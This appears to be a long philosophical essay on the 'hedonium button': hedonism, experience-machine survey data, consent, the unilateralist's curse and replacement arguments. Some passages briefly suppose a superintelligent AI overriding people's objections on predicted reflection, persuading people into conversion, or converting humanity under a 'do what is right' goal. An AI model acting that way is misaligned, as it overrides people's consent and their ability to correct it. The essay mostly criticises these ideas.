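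The argument won't persuade a hedonist who is happy to make the butterflies. The author calls this position "conceivable, but pretty absurd" but doesn't refute it. That reaction is also not entirely reliable when large numbers are involved, since people trying to picture a trillion butterflies probably picture the same cloud as people trying to picture a billion. But the essay is useful against people who find utilitarianism attractive because they imagine a galaxy full of cheerful families. Rosenqvist warned that critics of utilitarianism may be picturing the wrong case, and the same is true of some of its supporters.

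### What hedonism does not count

Shulman, who gave hedonium its name, has since objected to theories on which only pleasure and pain count. He would rather keep his memories, personal identity, knowledge and autonomy than have someone force pleasure drugs on him. He also wants to achieve things in reality rather than in an experience machine. He argues that because hedonism leaves such concerns out entirely, its followers can easily end up hostile to particular people, supposedly for those people's own sake.

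Suppose Ana badly wants Ben's book on the town's history to survive after she dies. A pluralist can give this wish some weight, which a weightier consideration can then override. A hedonist counts only Ana's feelings about it, not the wish itself. If she had the same feelings but wanted the book burnt, the hedonist's total would be the same. A hedonist can therefore override her wish without having to find anything that outweighs it.

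Shulman grants that even theories that count people's wishes may override them. A utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences might replace Ana and Ben with a billion simple minds that wanted only to exist. Shulman's objection gives people a reason to reject hedonism, but people who reject it might still press the button.

A hedonist would reply that a theory on which only pleasure is good must count nothing else. That is fair, so Shulman's objection will mostly persuade people who already think that Ana's wishes matter apart from her feelings. Philosophers have tried to find out how common that belief is by asking people about Nozick's experience machine.

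### Who would plug in?

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked readers to imagine floating in a tank while "superduper neuropsychologists" stimulated their brains through electrodes to give them the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. In a 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, trustworthy beings from another galaxy offer the machine to everybody, so nobody needs to stay out to help others. Those who plug in forget that they did so.

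Nozick thought people would refuse to plug into an experience machine, which could give them any experience they wanted, and that their refusal showed something matters to them besides how their lives feel from the inside. He suggested that people want to actually do certain things, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with reality.

Most people refuse. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that the philosopher Dan Weijers put the 1974 version to 79 people, and only 16% would plug in. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter description in 2018 and found that 71% refused. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 77% said they would not enter the machine and about 13% said they would.

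It doesn't follow that contact with reality is good in itself. Most people want money, but few philosophers conclude that money is good in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, on which so many people care about reality for its own sake because it really is valuable. That inference fails if something else explains the refusals better.

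One rival explanation is that people refuse because they ignore the terms of the story. Weijers found this in 34% of those who refused. Some feared the machine would break down, and others said they had responsibilities to their families. Setting aside all of that 34% still leaves about 55% of the whole sample who refused, against the 16% who accepted.

Philosophers seem to be no better than laypeople at imagining the experience machine as described. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2018) reports that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misimagined the scenario in some way, compared with 39% of laypeople. Philosophers have also read textbooks that treat refusal as the correct answer. The refusal of 77% of philosophers in the PhilPapers survey therefore deserves little more weight than anyone else's view.

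### Starting inside the machine

Another rival explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, lists several causes psychologists have proposed. People dislike a loss more than they like a gain of equal size. They avoid choices they may regret, and they stick with things they have already paid for, like a man with a painful tennis elbow who keeps playing because his club membership was expensive. A person who refuses the experience machine may likewise be holding on to a familiar life rather than to reality itself.

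In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed a test that reverses the choice by asking people to imagine they are already in a machine and can leave. If they value reality more than the machine's extra pleasure, they should choose reality from either starting point, but if they just dislike change, they will stay where they are both times.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by asking 72 American undergraduates to imagine being told that their brain had been in an experience machine by mistake. They could stay and forget what they had been told, or return to their real life. One group was told nothing about that life, another that they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

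The reversed story also has a status quo bias, but in favour of the machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) therefore tried to write a scenario that favoured neither side. A stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good. Participants had to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on his family and society.

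Rowland gave 81 people recruited online a similar story with one important difference. Boris would be equally happy whichever life he chose.

| Who is choosing | Study | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, now living in reality | Weijers | 84% |
| The participant, now in the machine and told nothing about real life | De Brigard | 54% |
| The participant, now in the machine and really a prisoner | De Brigard | 13% |
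| The participant, now in the machine and really a rich artist | De Brigard | 50% |
| Boris, who would enjoy the machine far more | Weijers | about 45% |
| Boris, who would be equally happy either way | Rowland | 90% |

Comparing the 84% with the 13%, as supporters of the status quo explanation often do, is misleading because life in prison is much worse than a typical participant's life. The students who heard nothing about their real lives, or heard that they were rich, make a better comparison, and about half of them chose to leave. Status quo bias probably explains part of the drop from 84%. But those who chose to leave were willing to give up everyone and everything they had ever known, in some cases for a life they knew nothing about, which suggests that reality mattered to them a good deal.

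Hindriks and Douven found some evidence for the other side when they offered people the machine as an escape from a future of almost entirely unpleasant experiences. Only 26% accepted, close to the 29% who accepted the ordinary offer. If the prospect of misery isn't enough to make people enter the machine, De Brigard's prisoners may have stayed in it largely because they were already there. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025), De Brigard still favours explanations of this kind and adds that people may be avoiding risk.

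We can learn more about the button from the two stories about Boris. Rowland argues that many people think reality is good in itself but pleasure is better. Such people would choose reality when happiness was equal and the machine when it offered vastly more pleasure, which is roughly the pattern in the table.

One criticism of Rowland's result is that participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a severe mistake. Rowland had anticipated this and asked people to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference.

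The other objection, which Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call the freebie problem in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, is harder to answer. If people can choose reality without giving up any pleasure, anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that it matters should choose it, so the choice reveals very little. Most of Rowland's participants did say that reality matters in itself, so they were probably doing more than hedging. But the experiment could not measure how much pleasure they would give up for it.

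When choosing reality meant giving up a lot of pleasure, slightly more than half of Weijers's participants chose pleasure. This makes it harder to use popular opinion against the button, because it suggests that many people are pluralists who might give up other goods for enough pleasure.

### From one life to a whole world

Boris's machine, however, offers him much more than pleasure. He will seem to have friends, overcome difficulties and feel grief. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, argues that this is why Nozick's machine and its variants all fail to test hedonism. They offer a rich life that might even let people pursue truth or beauty, so a person could plug in without being a hedonist.

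Inglis therefore imagined a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant high, like that of heroin, but no virtual world. She asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that people should want to achieve, and only 5.3% said yes.

No other experiment resembles the hedonium button as closely. The result suggests that people who would give up reality for a wonderful illusion would still refuse to give up both for bare pleasure. Some participants may have found the idea boring or disgusting, as people do when they picture goop, and failed to imagine the pleasure itself. Inglis also did not ask them to compare this future with another one, and did not tell them how intense the pleasure would be. A person might give the same answer about a future of mild contentment and one of ecstasy beyond anything humans have felt.

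The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the further doubt that connecting everybody may lead people to make a moral judgement, when the experiment is supposed to be about well-being, meaning what makes a life good for the person living it. This is an advantage for the button, where the question is what sort of world there should be.

Most of the other thought experiments ask what is best for one person, and hedonism about that is a different theory from hedonism about the value of worlds. Someone might believe that only pleasure is good for a person, but also that a world is better if it contains justice or great art. Someone else might refuse the experience machine because their children need them, but that reason doesn't apply to the button, which would convert the children too.

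In practice people don't keep these questions apart. Buscicchi describes an experiment in which Sven Nyholm told 182 undergraduates about a doctor called Richard, who sometimes enjoys his work, is often upset by it and finds it deeply fulfilling. In one version of the story Richard worked in a Red Cross field hospital, and in the other he worked in a Nazi death camp. On a seven-point scale, students' agreement that Richard was happy averaged 4.63 for the hospital and 3.54 for the camp, although both versions gave him the same feelings. If moral opinions can affect judgements about whether someone is happy, they can also affect judgements about whether Boris should live in a machine.

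The difference in scale also matters, and it can count for or against pressing the button. If Boris plugs in, billions of other people go on making friends and learning things, but nobody does after the button is pressed. A pluralist could easily let Boris plug in and still refuse to end all friendship on Earth. On the other hand, the machine can give Boris only one lifetime of human pleasures, while hedonium might contain far more pleasure than all human lives put together. The experiments give the pluralist decent evidence that most people value something besides pleasure, but they can't show how much hedonium it would take to replace a civilisation.

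### Explaining the preference away

Some hedonists accept that people prefer reality and try to explain why without granting that reality is good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all human desires, including those that seem to conflict with it. A child who keeps getting hurt by false beliefs might come to want the truth for its own sake, even though the truth was only useful for avoiding pain. Rawlette, writing as Sharon Hewitt, argued similarly in 2009 that people can't see where their reactions to the machine come from, so they shouldn't assume that those reactions reflect what is good.

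This may be right about where the desire for truth comes from, but the same argument applies to pleasure. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 essay pointed out that pleasure and pain are also ways of getting animals to seek some things and avoid others. If a useful origin discredits the desire for truth, it should also discredit the desire for pleasure. Rawlette would answer that people know directly that pleasure is good, by feeling it, but Carlsmith's objection to that answer applies here too.

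Nelson (2020), in *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism*, takes a more modest approach. He defends a simple form of hedonism about well-being, on which all pleasures share a common feeling and a life is as good for a person as its pleasures minus its pains. He first aims only to show that this theory is no less plausible than its rivals. If they are equally plausible, he prefers hedonism because it is simpler. Simplicity is a reasonable tiebreaker, but most of the dispute is about whether the theories are equally plausible. Until hedonists explain away the preference for reality, pluralists can say that their own view is more plausible.

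### Pummer's lopsided lives

Pummer's attack is more original because it starts from something pluralists themselves tend to believe. A woman might have a life with no pleasure and a terrible amount of pain, but also with knowledge, friendship and freedom. Her life might be worth something, but once the pain is bad enough, it seems that extra knowledge could not keep making her life better without limit.

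Hedonists don't count her knowledge at all, so their theory already implies this result. Pluralists have to add the limit to theirs, and Pummer argues that every way of doing so causes problems.

They could set a threshold, so that more knowledge and friendship can raise a life's value without limit only if its pain falls below that threshold. Suppose two lives are exactly alike, except that one falls just below the threshold and the other contains slightly more pain, which is enough to reach it. If both gain the same enormous amount of knowledge, the first becomes far more valuable, while the second's value stays below a fixed limit. The tiny difference in pain accounts for the whole difference in value. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity. Making the threshold vague may not help, because on the leading theory of vagueness there is still a sharp line, though its location is indeterminate.

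Pluralists could instead say that goods other than pleasure count for less and less as a life gains more of them, so their total contribution approaches a limit. Pummer illustrates this with four painless lives that each contain 100 units of pleasure and can gain at most 1,000 points from all other goods.

| Units of other goods | Points they add to the life |
|---|---|
| 5 | 300 |
| 200 | 999 |
| 500 | 999.99 |
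| 20,000,000 | 999.999 |

Going from 5 units to 200 adds 699 points, but going from 500 to 20 million adds less than a hundredth of a point. Pummer finds it hard to believe that friendship and knowledge could matter so much in one comparison and hardly at all in the other.

A pluralist might answer that somebody in constant agony couldn't acquire much knowledge or friendship. That is probably true of humans, but Pummer thinks there could be creatures who suffer at every moment and still attend to other things. He concludes that it is defensible to find hedonism less implausible than the alternatives, though he does not claim to have proved it. Similar arguments might support other simple theories, such as the view that only satisfied desires are good. He also acknowledges that Eden Lin has a good reply.

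Pummer writes about what is good for individuals, but pluralists who refuse to press the button face a version of the same problem in reverse. They have to say that pleasure without other goods can't make a world better without limit. If they set a threshold, a world with barely enough friendship could keep getting better without limit as bliss is added, while a world with one friendship fewer could not. If they let the value of bare pleasure level off, converting a second galaxy into hedonium adds almost nothing, however much the first one added.

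Levelling off is the easier of these to accept. Many people already feel that adding another trillion identical blissful minds to a universe that has a trillion would hardly improve it, and whether they are right depends partly on whether sameness matters. Unlike Yudkowsky's examples, a ceiling also gives pluralists a way to value hedonium somewhat while still preferring humanity. A ceiling that applies only to pleasure doesn't imply that dolorium is harmless.

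Hedonists also have to accept something strange. Most people would say that a life of very faint pleasure, however long, could never be better than a thousand years of ecstasy. Pummer admits that hedonists can't agree without running into hypersensitivity or ceilings of their own. He thinks they should give up this intuition, because the belief that longer pleasures are better is stronger. A pluralist can likewise decide that the belief in the value of friendship and knowledge is stronger than the dislike of ceilings.

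## The case that pressing would be wrong even if the result were better

Even if the pluralists are wrong and a world of hedonium would be better than a thriving human civilisation, it might still be wrong to press the button, just as it might be wrong for the surgeon to kill one patient to save five. Some people think nobody may kill or transform others without their consent, whatever the benefits. Others appeal to the rules that allow people with different values to live together, or to a statistical reason to distrust anyone ready to make such a decision alone.

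### Killing people who have not agreed to it

Philosophers call a moral rule a constraint if it forbids an act even when the act would have the better result. One example is a ban on killing people without their consent. Someone who accepts this constraint would refuse to kill Ben for a greater gain, or even to stop a stranger from killing two other people. If killing Ben merely counted as a loss of 500 units, a gain of 1,000 would make up for it. And if the aim were to have as few killings as possible, Ana would have to kill Ben whenever this would save the other two.

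A moral constraint can forbid transforming people as well as killing them, so pressing the button could be wrong even if conversion doesn't count as death. In Carlsmith's example, a neighbour drugs the physicist Phoebe and puts her in an experience machine. He seems to have wronged her even though she survives.

Few people think constraints are absolute. Rawlette would allow someone to kill one innocent person if this would almost certainly save 10,000. If saving enough lives can justify a killing, perhaps creating enough bliss can too. But Knutsson (2019) observes in *The world destruction argument* that the killings people find least objectionable prevent something bad, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone about to commit murder. Knutsson doesn't think that creating happier beings justifies killing.

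This seems true of the button. If Ana refuses to press it, the minds that would have enjoyed the hedonium never exist, so her refusal leaves none of them in distress. She can allow an exception to the constraint for disasters without allowing one for missed opportunities. This distinction is less useful against a negative utilitarian, who wants to press the button to prevent suffering.

Even a theory that gives no weight to happiness can protect people who want to live. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) defends a form of negative utilitarianism that recognises two basic needs, to avoid suffering and to run one's own life, and treats frustrating either as equally bad. Before anyone has a duty to end another person's suffering, they must ask whether that person accepts the suffering. If humanity accepts the pains of life, nobody has a duty to end humanity, and someone with a "Big Red Button"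 that would make everyone vanish has no part in the decision.

Häyry openly adjusts his theory to fit his own intuitions about particular cases, so it won't persuade a utilitarian who thinks autonomy matters only as a means to less suffering. But it lets a person refuse to press the button without claiming that anything in human life is good enough to outweigh its pains.

### Nobody chose to want to live

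A 2026 short story on LessWrong started an argument about consent. The narrator, a six-year-old called Emma, is looking forward to a "hedonium shockwave" that will reach the Earth in ten days and has already put out some stars. She expects to eat candy for dinner, own a mermaid doll that really works and become a princess who trains Pokémon, but the adults around her keep crying.

One reader thought that a universe of hedonium would clearly be better than one in which quadrillions of people had wonderful experiences. The reader still thought it would be wrong to convert anyone by force, because this would violate their property rights. Nobody gets to decide what happens to other people's things just because they could put them to better use.

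Another reader replied that property rights, which presumably include rights over one's own body, are only a rule of thumb. People respect them because this usually leads to more well-being, so someone who could produce hedonium might as well aim at well-being directly. The reader's example was an owner who puts down an incurably ill pet without its permission. But this example supports acting on behalf of creatures that can't refuse. Most people can refuse, and doctors don't kill an incurably ill patient who says she wants to go on living.

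The reader's better argument was that the wish to refuse comes from evolution. Evolution has made nearly every animal resist its own destruction, however much it suffers, and produce offspring with the same urges. Nobody consented to this either. On this view, people who reject hedonium in the name of freedom are only choosing the programming nature forced on them over the programming hedonium would force on them.

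People don't choose their most basic desires, but they don't choose the desire for pleasure either. Consent also doesn't require people to have chosen their own character. A woman who loves the sea because she grew up beside it can still refuse to move inland. And although nobody could have been asked for permission before evolution shaped their desires, the person with the button could ask people before pressing it.

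The argument is stronger for creatures in terrible pain whose instincts won't let them give up. The reader had in mind factory-farmed animals and the world's 800 million poorest people. But the party guest's button would do nothing for the animals, and the poor can speak for themselves, and most would presumably ask for money first.

A third reader suggested that a superintelligent AI might foresee what people would want after ideal reflection. If they were certain to end up wishing they had been converted sooner, it might be right to ignore their present objections. But if the AI were that certain, it could explain its reasons and wait for people to agree. Waiting would mean losing some pleasure, but that loss looks small compared with the risk that the prediction was wrong.

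### Living with people who disagree

Shulman opposes converting humanity for a different reason. He argues that human moral practice has always combined axiology with ways of dealing with people whose axiology differs. In a liberal society, a devout Catholic and a militant atheist would each like the country to be very different, but they share it and obey the same laws. So do families who care mostly about their own members.

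Most forms of utilitarianism leave out these arrangements. Shulman thinks that utilitarians of these kinds, if they had unlimited power, would favour outcomes ruinous for almost everyone now alive. Classical utilitarians might take every living thing's food to make more hedonium. Negative utilitarians might want to get rid of anything that could suffer.

Others might keep betting the universe at double or nothing. If each bet had a 51% chance of doubling the value of the universe and a 49% chance of destroying it, each bet would raise the expected value by 2%. Someone who cared only about expected value would always take the next bet. After ten bets, the chance that anything was left would be about 0.1%.

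Most people have a reason to keep any kind of utilitarian from gaining absolute power, and a button that converts everyone would give its owner that power. This reason doesn't depend on showing that utilitarians are wrong about what is good. A utilitarian would object to a button that made everybody devoutly religious, however sincerely its inventor believed this was for the best, and the inventor could object to the hedonium button on the same grounds.

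A similar thought applies to governments. Longtermists, who think it especially important to improve the far future, have argued that humanity should do much more to prevent catastrophes such as nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that one of the longtermists' main arguments would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They conclude that democratic governments can't use it to guide policy. The argument for the button goes further, since it would require the present generation to give up everything.

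Utilitarians may also have their own reasons to refuse. In *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, richard_ngo (2019) asked EA Forum readers about killing everyone to make room for happier beings. Shulman answered that utilitarians should want to bind themselves never to do such things, because other people would then be willing to trade and cooperate with them, and they would gain more this way than through conflict. Shlegeris said he no longer wanted to press the button partly because he had come to value cooperation more.

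Knutsson replied that a dictator powerful enough to ignore everyone else's wishes would gain nothing from being trustworthy. Even a utilitarian who wanted to make a binding promise might not be able to, because people can change their minds when the moment comes.

Shulman suggested that the dictator might still have reasons to hold back. They might be living in a computer simulation designed to show how they would treat other civilisations, or they might one day meet aliens. Their choice might also be evidence about what dictators on other planets do. If people who reason alike tend to act alike, a utilitarian who kills everyone to create hedonium should expect rulers elsewhere to kill for aims that utilitarians hate. Knutsson did not think that billions of lives should depend on such speculative considerations, which a new discovery about the universe could make irrelevant.

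Before making these suggestions, Shulman granted that someone could add details to the story until the dictator had no selfish or strategic reason to refrain. A consistent utilitarian in that position would commit the atrocity, and Shulman took this as a reason for everyone else to keep such people out of power. He said he wasn't defending utilitarianism and would mostly rely on contractarianism, the view that moral rules are terms on which people with different aims could agree to live together. He would reject the killing even if it had no practical drawbacks.

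This is a good reply for people who are not utilitarians, which is most people, but it doesn't give a committed utilitarian with the button in front of them a reason to care about the agreement. Trust is another problem. Knutsson noted that utilitarians may think it right to say whatever has the best results, so those who would press might have reason to deny it. richard_ngo answered that he would be dismayed if many people hid their moral views like this. A promise not to press is worth much less if others suspect that the theory behind it permits lying.

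### The unilateralist's curse

The statistical reason for refusing concerns the presser's own judgement, so it applies only to someone who believes hedonium is better without knowing it for certain. Any real presser would be in that position.

Suppose that 20 people each have a hedonium button, and that pressing would in fact be a terrible mistake. All 20 want what is best for everybody. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that pressing would be good, and one person's mistake has no bearing on another's. The chance that any given person holds back is 0.9, so the chance that all of them do is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.12. The chance that at least one person presses is therefore

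1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Although each person judges correctly nine times out of ten, humanity has an 88% chance of ending by mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the person who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much. Similarly, when anyone can act alone, the person with the highest opinion of the idea decides for everyone in practice.

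In their model, each person's estimate equals the true value of an act plus a random error that is equally likely to be positive or negative, so nobody is biased. If an act's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the errors, a single person has about a 16% chance of thinking it worthwhile. The chance that somebody acts rises to about 50% with four people and 97% with 20.

One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

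Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. The simplest first step is for the 20 people to share their evidence and arguments, which may change the minds of those who are mistaken. But they may not know who the others are, and some information is dangerous to share. People also often still disagree after hearing all the same arguments, and philosophers have been arguing about hedonism since ancient Greece.

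People can also correct for the curse privately. A sensible bidder offers less than their own estimate of an item's value, because winning would mean that everybody else thought it was worth less. Ana should likewise ask what she would believe about hedonium if she learnt that she was the most enthusiastic of everyone with a button. In one version of the model, somebody who shares the decision with one other person should act only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with three others the threshold rises to a full standard deviation. To work this out, Ana would need to know roughly how many people had buttons and to put a number on the value of the world. Bostrom and colleagues accept that such calculations will often be too hard for people.

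Their remaining suggestion is to defer to the group, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Ana can keep believing in hedonium as long as she doesn't act on that belief. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest of the 20 people decide, would cut the risk in the example from 88% to 10%. A majority vote would cut it to less than one in a million, because 11 people would have to make the same mistake. Where a vote is impossible, each person can imagine one and act on the result they expect. People can also defer to existing laws and customs, nearly all of which forbid killing everybody.

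The vote works this well only if people make their mistakes independently. If all 20 learnt their ethics from the same book, they may all make the same mistake. A commenter on the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinion on some topic from the same guru. Their agreement looks like a broad consensus but reflects only one person's judgement.

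It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three people able to take an action favour it, but almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. They don't settle who should have a say, but they note that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because people who disliked the idea never acquired the means. This matters even if Ana has the only hedonium button in the world, because everybody else who could have built one may have decided not to.

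### Galileo and the giantess

Deferring to the group would also have prevented some admirable acts. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman. It also notes that a 2013 draft of Bostrom and colleagues' paper mentioned Galileo, who on this principle should perhaps have obeyed the Church. The essay argues that people already face so much pressure to conform that another rule against acting alone would mostly slow progress.

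Bostrom and colleagues answer that history may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public, and grant that the curse may have done more good than harm in societies that were far too obedient for other reasons.

The objection has some force as a general point about dissent, but it does little to justify pressing the button. Schindler and Tubman rescued people who wanted to be rescued. If Galileo had been wrong about the Sun, later astronomers could have corrected him. Pressing the button would change billions of people against their will and leave nobody to correct a mistake.

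Another commenter on the essay raised a more serious difficulty, which is that the curse assumes everyone is trying to promote the same good. If Ana and Ben disagree about hedonium because one of them has made a mistake, Ben's view gives Ana a reason to doubt her own. But perhaps there is no fact about whether hedonium is better, and they just want different things. In that case Ana isn't overestimating anything, so the curse gives her no reason to hold back. To justify holding back, she would need a reason like Shulman's for not imposing her values on Ben.

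The mathematics also counts against requiring everybody's permission. Suppose that pressing would be good, and that each of the 20 people has a 10% chance of wrongly vetoing it. The chance of at least one veto is then 88%. Bostrom and colleagues compare such cases to the Norse myth of Baldr, a god whom the underworld would release if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he was not released. A rule that needs unanimous agreement among eight billion people is hopeless as a way of finding the best outcome, so anyone who insists on it for the button has to believe that consent matters in itself.

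### Replacing everyone with someone happier

Critics of negative utilitarianism have used a case like the button for decades. They argue that if only suffering counts, anybody who could painlessly kill every sentient being ought to do so, and they conclude that the theory must be wrong. According to Knutsson, Ingemar Hedenius made this argument in Swedish in 1955, and R. N. Smart made it in English three years later.

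Many people who repeat the world destruction argument against negative utilitarianism prefer classical utilitarianism. Knutsson argues that they cannot fairly make this objection, because their own theory would also require killing everyone if happier beings could replace us. Dale Jamieson described this replacement argument in 1984, but other philosophers have barely mentioned it since. Knutsson collects five cases in which one of the two theories approves of killing everyone painlessly.

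| Case | What the killing achieves | Theory that approves |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | It ends all suffering on Earth | Negative utilitarianism |
| Paradise with Suffering | It prevents some suffering, possibly mild and brief, in a paradise | Negative utilitarianism |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | It prevents a future with more suffering than happiness | Classical utilitarianism |
| Suboptimal Earth | It makes room for beings with more well-being in total | Classical utilitarianism |
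| Suboptimal Paradise | It replaces a paradise without suffering with beings who have slightly more well-being in total | Classical utilitarianism |

The hedonium button is a version of Suboptimal Earth, or of Suboptimal Paradise if the Singularity has gone well. In these cases the gain can be tiny. If Ana and Ben would have 60 units of pleasure and their replacements would have 61, a classical utilitarian has to approve of replacing them.

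Knutsson uses these cases to argue that the objection to classical utilitarianism is at least as persuasive as the objection to negative utilitarianism, so people need some other reason to prefer the classical theory. He isn't trying to refute classical utilitarianism. He considers three ways its defenders might resist his argument.

Defenders of replacement might argue that it would not be so terrible. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly about wiser and happier beings taking over from humanity, imagining a starry sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot". He may have in mind a peaceful and gradual change, since he does not say that anyone should kill us. Knutsson answers that a negative utilitarian can describe the future vividly too. Torturers of the late twentieth century could cause far more intense pain than earlier ones, and future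 torturers may be able to cause even more. An image of future torture chambers should therefore make extinction sound acceptable if the image of happy robots does.

Classical utilitarians might also reply that killing everyone is very unlikely to be the best option in real life. Knutsson thinks this reply helps negative utilitarianism about as much. If humans died out, another species might evolve and spread suffering through space. Advanced AI may be the technology most likely to cause human extinction, and it could then create enormous numbers of suffering beings, so a negative utilitarian would have good reason to fear extinction by AI. A classical utilitarian who trusted an AI to fill the galaxy with happy beings might welcome that extinction. The reply fails in the button case, because the story stipulates that pressing has the result the utilitarian wants.

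Finally, utilitarians might say that they do the most good by becoming people who would never kill, rather than by calculating the results of each act. This is sensible advice for ordinary life. But as Knutsson points out, the theory still implies that killing everyone is right whenever it has the best result. It might even imply that a few powerful people should be prepared to do it.

Some utilitarians accept the conclusion. In the discussion under richard_ngo's question, Halstead wrote that evolution explains many moral intuitions about particular cases, so they are a poor test of a theory. He preferred to start from two general claims, that only subjective experience matters and that personal identity does not. To support the second claim, he asked readers to imagine being vaporised in their sleep and replaced by a perfect clone a millisecond later. He couldn't see why this would be bad.

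Personal identity might not be important, but replacement by a clone is much easier to accept than replacement by hedonium. A clone that replaced a sleeping woman would wake up with her memories, finish her work and look after her children. Hedonium would do none of these things. A person could therefore agree that identity is unimportant because a clone continues everything she cares about, and still refuse to press the button because hedonium would continue none of it.

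Michael St. Jules, another participant, described utilitarian theories that would sometimes prevent replacement. One is critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up the well-being in each whole life and counts a new life as an improvement only if its well-being exceeds some minimum. Suppose the minimum is 20 units. Ana and Ben already exist, so letting them live adds their full 60 units. Replacing them with one being whose life contains 70 units adds only 70 − 20 = 50, so the theory favors letting them live.

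Hedonium with 1,000 units of pleasure in a single mind would still score higher than them, since 1,000 − 20 = 980. But if the same pleasure were divided among 100 minds with 10 units each, each would fall below the minimum, and the total would be 100 × (10 − 20) = −1,000. The decision would then depend on how many minds a lump of hedonium contained, which is strange. Views like this also deny that replacement always makes the world better, so they don't help someone who has already granted that it does.

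### If everyone agreed

In the same discussion, Wei Dai proposed a case without coercion. He imagined that almost all humans had become utilitarians and settled the universe, and that somebody then invented a way to replace them with beings who had greater well-being. Under utilitarianism, it would be right for them to replace themselves voluntarily. St. Jules found this much less repugnant than the original case. He argued that if everybody agrees and accepts the consequences, a person who still objects is in effect trying to overrule them all.

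He seems to be right that universal agreement would remove much of the case against pressing. Pressing would not kill anyone against their will, and there would be no one with different values to cooperate with. Some religions forbid suicide, but if everyone agreed to press, none of their followers would still accept that rule.

Häyry reaches a similar conclusion about extinction. He thinks it would be rational for humanity to die out by unanimous choice, because this would end human suffering, but he denies that anyone has a duty to bring it about. In his view, if humanity chooses to continue, those who disagree may end their own lives but nobody else's. Even this right has limits, and his example is the stockbrokers who jumped from skyscrapers after the crash of 1929 and left their families destitute. Volunteers for hedonium might likewise abandon people who needed them, although converting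 everyone would leave no dependants behind.

Unanimity is a very hard condition to meet, though. Wei Dai wrote of almost all humans. If 99.9% of eight billion people agreed, eight million would still refuse, and their objection would be as good as Phoebe's.

Children are a further problem for consent. Emma can't wait for the shockwave, but she has agreed only to candy and a mermaid doll. Several readers of the story thought the shockwave would tear her body apart for raw material. Parents often consent to things such as operations on a child's behalf, but usually to give the child a longer or healthier life. People who wanted everyone's real agreement could stop having children and wait about 18 years for the youngest to grow up.

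The worry about error would also remain. If billions of people had independently thought about hedonium and all decided in favour, their agreement would be impressive evidence. But one reader of the story remarked that it would be a bad sign if a superintelligent AI could not talk a few stupid humans into coming willingly. If an AI could persuade anybody of anything, people's agreement would be no better evidence than that of the guru's followers.

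## Proposals to leave people alone and convert everything else

Human bodies are a negligible part of all matter, so someone who wants to fill the universe with hedonium could spare everyone who refuses and lose almost none of the bliss. Such a plan does the opposite of the party guest's button, which converts people and leaves everything else as it is.

### The Milky Way preserve

Bostrom's plan comes from a part of *Superintelligence* about what goal to give a superintelligent AI. One option is to tell it to do whatever is morally right. People disagree about ethics and may all be mistaken, but such an AI could presumably work out what is right better than they can. In a milder version, the AI does what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, so long as this is morally permissible.

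Bostrom noticed that either instruction could be fatal. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, only the best act is permissible, so people's wishes could not affect the AI's choice, and it would convert them along with everything else it could reach. They would lose more than an ordinary lifespan, because a friendly superintelligence could have given them far longer and richer lives.

He therefore suggested converting everything except "a small preserve, say the Milky Way". A hundred billion galaxies would still go to pleasure. In the one that remained, people and animals could thrive for billions of years. If every galaxy would make about the same amount of hedonium, the preserve costs

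1 ÷ 100,000,000,000 = 0.000000001%

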